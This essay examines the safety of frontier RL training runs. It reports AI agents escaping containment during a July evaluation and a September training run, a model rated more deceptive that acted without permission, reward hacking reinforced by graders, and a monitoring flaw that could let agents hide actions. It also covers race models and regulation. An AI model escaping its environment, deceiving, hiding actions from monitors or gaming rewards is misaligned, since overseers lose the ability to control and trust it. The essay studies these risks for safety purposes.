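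This was an evaluation, in which a developer measures a model without changing its parameters, so it is not direct evidence about training runs. It is still relevant because RL training uses much the same set-up of agents, tools and a scoring program, and OpenAI responded by changing how it trains models.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately responded to the incident by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed the work case by case and let some of it resume.

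On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the July break-in. The requirement didn't apply to the models that did break in, because OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before. OpenAI has since said that it needs a broader approach than the framework.

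On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, as it reported the following month in *Path to Astra*.

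The training incident came on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes at length, reported that it used this access to query a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. (Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), links the pause to a wider series of incidents in which agents had got into sensitive systems.)

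Containment failed in both July and September. No serious damage from the September incident is known.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had tightened its security, and models in training no longer have live internet access.

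OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life, with a safety review between them. During research, the model stays in a closed environment. During internal deployment, employees can connect it to the wider internet and the company's code and Slack messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The last stage is release to customers. The order makes sense because the model has the least access when OpenAI knows the least about how it behaves.

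### Why RL training with tools differs from pre-training a chatbot

A model only predicts text during pre-training, but during RL training with tools it runs commands, opens files and sends requests to other programs. These actions have effects before anyone knows how the finished model will behave.

The model's alignment is also unfinished. Developers teach a model to be honest and to stay within its instructions in the later stages of training, when it also learns to use tools. Halfway through, it may be good at hacking without having learned when not to hack. In August, OpenAI said it was now applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of RL runs on its most capable models, which implies that it had previously left some stages out.

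Many copies of the model also act at once. Suppose that a lab gives its model 500 tasks and has 16 copies try each one, the number of attempts DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. That makes 8,000 copies. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to get into something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one of them will is

1 − 0.9999^8000 ≈ 55%

After 1,000 such rounds, the lab should expect about 800 attempts. Someone who tested the model 100 times before the run would probably have seen no attempts.

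Training can then make the behaviour more common. Under DeepSeek's formula, if 4 of 16 copies succeed honestly, each gets a push of about +1.7. If the task is too hard to do honestly and only one copy succeeds, by cheating, that copy gets about +3.9. So if the grader doesn't detect the cheating, training reinforces it most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do honestly. OpenAI may use a different formula, but any method that rewards results has some version of this problem. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

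An evaluation does not update the model, so the July agents behaved as their earlier training had left them. If they had behaved the same way in a training run and the scoring program had rewarded it, the next version of the model would have been more likely to repeat the behavior.

Pre-training still matters, because it gives the model much of the ability that RL then puts to use. Pre-training a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute is fairly safe if the lab leaves it as a text predictor. If the lab then gives the model tools and rewards it for results, it will be more capable than a smaller model acting in the same environment.

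### What a safety case for a training run must argue

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, like those other safety-critical industries use, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI training can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

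The word "continuing" matters because a model changes slightly every day during training. A safety case for a bridge can rest on a finished design, but an AI developer has to renew the safety case for a model as the run goes on.

The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the technical guidelines into alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI has also proposed rules about who approves a training run. A safety case based on these guidelines would have to establish four claims, each of which could be wrong.

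| Claim | Evidence or measures that OpenAI proposes | How the claim could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward harmful behaviour | Agents and people check the training tasks; graders penalise cheating | Nobody has found the loophole yet |
| The model can't reach anything it could damage | Partly trained frontier models attack the closed environment first | A later version of the model is better at this than the ones used in the test |
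| Staff will notice harmful behaviour and stop it in time | Live monitoring, records that nobody can alter, automatic pauses | The model hides what it is doing, or false alarms swamp the staff |
| People with the power to say no have examined the case | Several senior managers can each veto the run | All of them want the run to finish |

In one of its technical guidelines, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to leave out thoughts that reveal misbehavior, and the monitors that read the reasoning would lose one of their best warning signs.

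The veto goes further than OpenAI's earlier rules. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group makes recommendations and the company's leaders can reject them. Under the new guidelines, according to 凤凰网, the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review a run's safety case, and any one of them could stop the run. The run's managers would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, though presumably they answer for the run's success too.

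A safety case would also have to show that the layers of protection don't all fail for the same reason. In the earlier example of 800 attempts, suppose containment stops 99.9% of them and monitoring catches 95% of the rest in time. If the two layers fail independently, the expected number of undetected escapes per run is 800 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.04, which means about a 4% chance of at least one. But an attempt sophisticated enough to get past containment may also be sophisticated enough to evade monitoring. If every attempt that beats containment also beats monitoring, the chance rises to 55%.

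These percentages are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since a gap that one copy finds is open to all the others. But the comparison shows why listing several safeguards isn't enough. A developer needs evidence about how the safeguards fail together, which is much harder to get than evidence about each one.

According to OpenAI, its monitoring system uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. If agents attempted a million tasks a day and the detectors wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day, far too many for people to read. If the investigators dismissed 99% of these, staff would get 10 a day.

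OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This process can take up to an hour, in which 1,000 agents each acting every 10 seconds could take 360,000 actions. By November OpenAI could stop the models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家, so nearly all the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop. The September guidelines shorten the delay in one case, because a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

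### What safety engineers object to

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) conclude that AI researchers, in adapting the idea, have left out much of what made it work.

Their main objection is that most AI safety cases are about deployment. A developer builds a model, tests it, finds nothing too alarming and argues that it is safe to release. In aerospace, they point out, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. A proper safety case starts before development and continues until the system goes out of use.

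This is a little hard on the earlier work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers Feakins and his co-authors criticise, says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training as development. Feakins and his co-authors acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses a system's whole life. But including training in a definition does not show what the argument for a training run would look like.

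OpenAI's proposal partly answers the main objection, because it requires an argument while the model is still being made. It responds less well to an objection from Feakins and colleagues, who criticise a proposal for a separate pre-training safety case because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. OpenAI's guidelines cover only RL training. They leave out the choice of pre-training data and the model's size and design, all of which affect how dangerous the model will be once it has tools. They also stop before internal deployment, where the model gets wider access. OpenAI's November post does connect the stages, but a review between two stages comes too late to change the decisions made in the first.

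A new lab should ask whether to train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute before it starts pre-training. Once it has paid for pre-training, its managers will find it very hard to veto the RL run that makes the model worth selling.

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms what the company had already decided. Several managers can veto a run, which gives some protection against this. A log of known hazards that names a person responsible for each one, which Feakins and colleagues recommend, also helps. They say that whoever accepts a remaining risk must record what the company did to reduce it. British law often requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they must keep reducing them until further safety measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

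That rule works badly for AI at present. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a model of a new size will try to escape its environment. The paper acknowledges that quantitative methods may not work well here. It also notes that even a tiny chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite, so no amount of spending would be grossly too much.

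Other industries have standards for what a safety case must establish, and often a regulator who can reject it. OpenAI has neither for its training runs. It chooses which hazards to consider, sets the acceptable level of risk, writes the argument and approves it. Feakins and his co-authors warn against copying the form of a safety case without the methods behind it. So far, OpenAI has published only guidelines and no completed case for a particular run.

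### What METR and Redwood could confirm

Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account. In August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, both published reports on the July break-in. METR was able to determine how many agents took part and form a view of why.

In October the two organisations reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. A flaw like this could make containment and monitoring fail together.

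OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The public therefore has independent evidence of serious gaps in OpenAI's monitoring but only the company's word that it has closed them. OpenAI's own tests before it resumed training also found weaknesses, which it says it repaired. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, the company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open that they might manage it with some effort.

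OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside organisations that will carry out further checks inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their safeguards, whether tough tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have behaved this way in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo's findings are reassuring on all four points, OpenAI will have a good part of a safety case.

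The assessors can't disclose everything they learn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Thezvi approves of the four choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

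### Whether a new lab could bear the cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much compute as the models use to produce the answers and actions being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between types of work. The company also says that making its research environments secure caused "great cost and delays". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI has not given a total for any of these.

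The example lab with a $280 million run could afford the extra compute. If half the money goes to RL, monitoring would add at most 20% of $140 million, or $28 million. The actual figure would be lower, because part of the RL compute is used to adjust the parameters, which doesn't need this kind of monitoring.

Pauses would cost more than monitoring. If the lab spreads its run over 100 days, its chips cost $2.8 million a day. Two pauses as long as OpenAI's, of 14 and 11 days, would cost about $70 million with the chips idle. Monitoring would bring the total to $98 million, about a third of the cost of the run. A lab as well funded as Inflection could have paid that. The lab could also recover some of the money by running smaller experiments during the pauses, as OpenAI did in August.

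Staffing is the harder part. OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when something looks seriously wrong, and they have half an hour to decide. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person from each team on duty around the clock takes about 13 people working 40-hour weeks. Inflection had about 40 employees in total. Fewer people are needed if they are on call and can sleep between alerts, but they must know enough to judge whether an agent is attacking something or just debugging its own code.

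A new lab would have one advantage over OpenAI, because it could keep its training environments off the live internet from the first day. Much of OpenAI's expense came from moving existing work into safer environments while its researchers were still using the old ones, and a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved by 18 August. The new lab's web tasks would be somewhat less realistic, but OpenAI has now accepted the same loss.

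A new lab would find the delay harder to accept, because it usually needs an impressive model to raise its next funding round. Even OpenAI complained that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and used this to argue for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's Greek report, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. xAI had already done RL on a very large scale without explaining how it contained its model, and nothing forced it to accept a similar delay or competitive disadvantage.

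### Were these ordinary security failures?

A sceptic could say that this has little to do with large training runs. On this view, OpenAI set up its systems badly and some software exploited that, as computer worms have done for decades. The company would then need better security engineers.

A good deal of evidence suggests that the incidents resulted from poor management rather than from the amount of compute. OpenAI itself blamed a configuration error for the September incident, and before August it had not monitored all the training in which models used tools. Astra, its strongest model at the time, was not involved in the July incident. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California describes the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro. These are allegations, and critics would be likely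 to make them after any accident.

Anthropic also suggested that the problem was specific to OpenAI. It said its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that may require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic is a competitor, and the same article says every major AI lab had recently reported cyber incidents, so one company's bad habits can't be the whole explanation.

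The sceptic's view also leaves out the model's abilities, which affect how much harm a mistake in OpenAI's systems can do. In 2023, GPT-4 couldn't replicate on its own even when testers set it up to try, so a similar mistake would probably have had no consequences then. But in OpenAI's tests before it resumed training, agents found previously unknown software flaws, whereas an ordinary worm can only use the flaws its author programmed it to exploit.

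The two incidents show that a model with tools and enough capability can get out of its environment during a training run as well as during a test, even at a company with far more security staff than a new lab would have. The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI announced stronger network isolation, though the company was still putting those controls in place. The incidents don't show that the danger grows with training compute. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used to train the models involved, so outsiders can't compare them with GPT-4 or with each other on that measure. Better algorithms and more RL could account for much of the difference in ability.

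Suleyman's claim therefore still looks reasonable for the kind of run he described, which would have produced a chatbot without autonomy. But if "not dangerous" means that a model can't affect anything outside the cluster before its release, the claim is wrong for a frontier run in 2026. It is less clear whether such a run could do catastrophic damage. In September the model got only limited access and OpenAI stopped it, which is mildly reassuring about the company's monitoring but is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do.

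The best evidence for separating the effects of size from those of training comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that wasn't involved in either incident. OpenAI cancelled its release in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes pressed ahead without asking permission, even turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to keep the same pre-trained base model and put it through further RL. It evidently believes that the fault lay in the later training, which it could redo, and that the base model, the most expensive part, was safe to keep.

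## Competition, the newest labs and the proposals to slow down

A lab that pauses loses ground to its rivals, and OpenAI later complained that its September pause had this effect. A lab may fear pausing more when it has more rivals, so a new lab could make the established ones less careful even if its own model causes no harm. Suleyman denied that Inflection had any such effect.

### A mathematical model of the race

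*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

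A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with haste. If µ is 2, one team can be up to 2 points more capable than another, but dropping every precaution gains a team only 1 point.

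Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own level alone. Suppose there are four teams, with µ = 2 and e = 1, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each has a one in four chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. An extra win is worth s × e to the team, the difference between succeeding itself and a rival succeeding, so it gains 0.005s. But it would have won a quarter of the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.0025. The gain equals the loss when s is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster at equilibrium is 50%.

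A fifth team lowers each team's chance of winning to one in five. A team's own carelessness matters only when that team wins, so the loss from it shrinks to 0.002. The balance moves to s = 0.4 and the chance of a disaster rises to 60%. For n teams the formula is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, they give these chances of a disaster:

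| What each team knows | Four teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 60% | 67% | 36% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 61% | 67% | 39% | 45% |

Adding a fifth team raises the risk by 6 to 20 percentage points. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk more than removing the fifth team does. Giving the teams more information raises the risk, a result the paper describes as surprising.

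Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of a disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In the last row of the table, where everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which is just low enough that it isn't worthwhile for the second team to cut its own safety and overtake. A newcomer that everyone knows to be third or lower therefore doesn't affect the leader's safety. By this reasoning, Inflection, whose largest known run was half the size of GPT-4's, probably made nobody less careful once its results were public. It could have made rivals less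 careful earlier, when they knew only that it had ordered 22,000 chips.

### Assumptions that fail in practice

Nobody can measure µ or e for real labs, so the percentages in the table aren't forecasts. The model can show the direction of each factor's effect if its assumptions are roughly right, but several of them aren't.

The paper's model assumes a single race with a single winner. Real labs release new AI systems every few months and the lead changes hands, so a lab that has an accident can lose customers and staff before the next round. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter points out that developers have some incentive to be safe because a system must behave properly to be useful. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra fits this, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. The commenter also suggests adding a government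 regulator, which the model lacks.

A lab can cause a disaster without winning the race, so assuming that only the winner can cause one understates the danger of adding a lab. DeepSeek has never had the best model, but anyone can download its models and remove their safeguards. If each of four labs independently had a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A fifth lab with the same 10% chance would raise that to 41%, even if it never led and no other lab sped up in response.

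The labs' capabilities aren't independent either, because researchers move between labs and some labs train on the outputs of others' models. A leader that speeds up therefore helps its followers speed up too, an effect the model leaves out.

### The argument that others will build it anyway

The usual reply to all this is that a lab achieves nothing by staying out. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that half of the thesis on which Anthropic's founders started the company was that powerful AI is coming whether or not careful labs are at the frontier. Suleyman said much the same about Inflection.

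This is partly right, because one more lab in a crowded field makes little difference to when a dangerous ability first appears, so long as the others carry on as before. Suppose that each of four labs, working independently, will reach the ability at a random time in the next 12 months. The first will get there after 12/5 = 2.4 months on average. With a fifth lab the average is 12/6 = 2 months, so the newcomer brings the date forward by about 12 days. A second lab joining a single one would bring it forward by two months, from six to four. But if all five labs reason this way and one of them would have been enough, together they bring the date forward by four months, from six to two.

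Dario Amodei says that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the leading lab had never existed, its closest rival would probably have reached the same point within months. This supports the claim that somebody will build the models. It also suggests that restraint by the leader would gain roughly a few months, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

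Other labs may not carry on as before when a new one enters. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. The new lab clearly hurried an older one, though Altman didn't say that OpenAI would test those models any less. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Amodei concedes in the second part of his essay on pacing that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though this reflects badly on his own company.

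The forum comment *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* answers "at least a little". The commenter thinks there are few real frontier labs, so each one puts some pressure on OpenAI to release products with less care. This is only an opinion, but a fair guess at the size of the effect.

There is also evidence that one lab can make others more careful, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Nobody outside the companies can check this claim. But when Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators access similar to its own employees', OpenAI promised the same.

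Thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab that races to the top in both senses also draws others into the race to superintelligence. He adds that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the example would be less powerful. If so, setting a good example is a weaker reason to be at the frontier than it first appears. It is weaker still for a new lab, because a start-up with no record and few job offers to make has little influence over how OpenAI behaves.

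When some labs delayed training in 2026, at least one competitor did not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic. By then OpenAI had resumed training, and Anthropic was delaying its next run. These months show that one lab's restraint doesn't stop the others. Whether it slows them is unclear, because Google might well have released the same models on the same dates if no lab had delayed.

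### The labs founded since 2024

Many newcomers have still entered the field. Reporters use the term "neolabs" for companies, usually started by well-known researchers from the big labs, that pursue long-term research before products. The Economist counted 29 such labs founded over two years, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). Together they had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code, often as research demonstrations.

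Safe Superintelligence is among the best known of the new labs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within four months. Nvidia later invested $5 billion, bringing the lab's reported total to $8 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. It already has a product, Tinker, which customers use to fine-tune AI models for their own purposes.

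Funding limits the size of the training runs these labs could pay for. A run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would cost about $3 billion.

| Funding | Largest run it could pay for |
|---|---|
| Average neolab, $0.8 billion | 27 times GPT-4 |
| Thinking Machines, $2 billion | 68 times GPT-4 |
| Safe Superintelligence, $8 billion | 270 times GPT-4 |

No lab would spend all its money on one run. Most of the 29 also have less than the average, because a few have raised so much. But Safe Superintelligence could pay for the larger of the two runs listeners asked Suleyman about and still have $5 billion left.

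Both companies describe careful aims. Safe Superintelligence says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that it will advance its systems' abilities while keeping safety ahead. Thinking Machines wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. Beyond these aims, an outsider needs to know which test result would make each company stop. Neither was among the twelve companies whose safety policies METR compared in December 2025.

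A lab without a product is safer in some respects. Criminals can't misuse a model that nobody outside the company can use, and no sales team is pressing for a launch date. The company can also spend months on a safety problem as long as its investors are patient. Suleyman thought the main danger was that models spread, which implies that such a lab is fairly safe.

Having no product does little to reduce the dangers inside a lab and mostly makes them harder for outsiders to see. Even without customers, the company can use its model to build the next one, an agent can escape during training, and a thief can steal the parameters. There are no users to find the model's faults, independent testers can't buy access, and no release obliges the company to publish a report. A lab with no sales also falls below the revenue threshold in the three US state laws, however much money it has raised. It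 is probably safer than a lab that releases a similar model with weak safeguards, but the public has to rely on the company's own account for nearly everything else.

A lab that sells nothing may not ease the race either. It should put less commercial pressure on OpenAI, because it doesn't take OpenAI's customers. But in the racing model, labs compete to be first to build a powerful AI, and Safe Superintelligence says openly that it wants to build one. Rivals who can't see its progress may assume it is close.

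Tinker raises a different problem, because fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Thinking Machines runs the training for its customers, so it can at least look at what they do, which nobody can do when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

Some newer groups are working on different designs. Singh mentions Conjecture, a start-up that has investigated deliberately limited systems whose reasoning people can follow, and the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that wants safety mechanisms whose guarantees can be analysed before a system is used. If either succeeded, its contribution to safety wouldn't depend on winning the race.

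### From the open-weights letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, many AI companies were campaigning against new limits. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models after reports that the Trump administration might restrict them (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

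By September the biggest labs were asking for limits on themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules, including shared standards for when development should slow or stop. Employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei used that phrase in the title of an essay on 12 September.

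Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned very little from the models of the time.

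He proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China and others. He said the second step needs government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law. He also said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

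*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period. On 29 September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. But it is voluntary, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

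The government may already have more control over new models than the accord suggests. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described an unpublished Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. Conner couldn't establish which models it covers or who has access to the text, and a new lab can hardly plan around the framework without reading it.

### What Amodei and Altman proposed on 30 November

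Two months after the accord, Congress had passed no new law. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for federal legislation. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps towards these principles, but most of the steps are weaker than what he wants Congress to require.

| Principle | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before each new training run, internal use and commercial release | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months |
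| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block a dangerous model | Tests its models before release, with some outside testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like an employee's | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next | A trial wait of 14 days |
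| Pacing the frontier | No further training or release past set levels of ability without better safeguards | Has postponed its next pre-training run |

The power to block internal training would be the largest change. The US state laws that apply regulate what a company publishes and reports, and none lets an official forbid a training run. In effect, Amodei is asking Congress to impose on every lab a rule much like the one Anthropic dropped in February because it wouldn't follow the rule alone. His request is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave at the time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the same remedy, an agreement that lets all the teams move away from the equilibrium together.

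Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Suppose AI help halves the time each new generation takes, from 180 days to 90, then 45, and so on. With no waiting period, any number of generations would fit into 360 days. With a 60-day wait after each one, they would stay at least 60 days apart, and people would have that long to study each model before it helped to build another. The real effect would be weaker, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Someone would also have to decide whether a model is advanced enough for the rule to apply. Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety research and covers only models that advance the frontier, so it wouldn't slow a new lab that was catching up.

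Amodei also said that Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will postpone it again if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model's parameters against theft and improve its alignment training. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

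UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and compliance teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. Smaller research runs continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

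Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It is modest compared with Anthropic's recent pace, which METR put at about twice that of a year earlier. At that pace, even a lab that halted all progress for six weeks every year would still move about 1.8 times as fast as it had a year earlier (2 × 46/52). The delay's timing matters more than its length, because it comes before pre-training, whereas OpenAI paused after its models were already acting in the world. Anthropic has spent relatively little on the new model, so stopping now would waste little money, and the safeguards will be in place from the start.

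A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. A lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each of a series of capability thresholds between these limits. Passing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model.

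They suggest measuring ability partly by perplexity, which is the average error from the scaling laws in another form:

perplexity = exp(L)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens among which the model is choosing, so lower is better. In the formula from Hoffmann's team, the hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss L from 1.94 to 1.81 and perplexity from 7.0 to 6.1. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although rivals could learn something from it.

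Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a threshold because it reflects improvements in algorithms and data. But it is an average error, so it is a poor measure of any particular dangerous skill. It also doesn't capture most of the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became far better at mathematics through training that wasn't meant to reduce perplexity. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, which would have to detect such a change. For their results to be comparable, labs would have to measure perplexity on the same text in the same way.

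In the racing model's table, teams that know each other's capabilities take slightly more risk than teams that know only their own, which is another reason for caution about publishing such figures. But the difference is at most 3 percentage points, and any agreement on thresholds would need some shared measure, so OpenAI is probably right to publish the figures.

### Who is outside the arrangements

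That week, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) also quote Suleyman as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation". Microsoft, where he now runs AI, is not on the list of companies that signed the accord.

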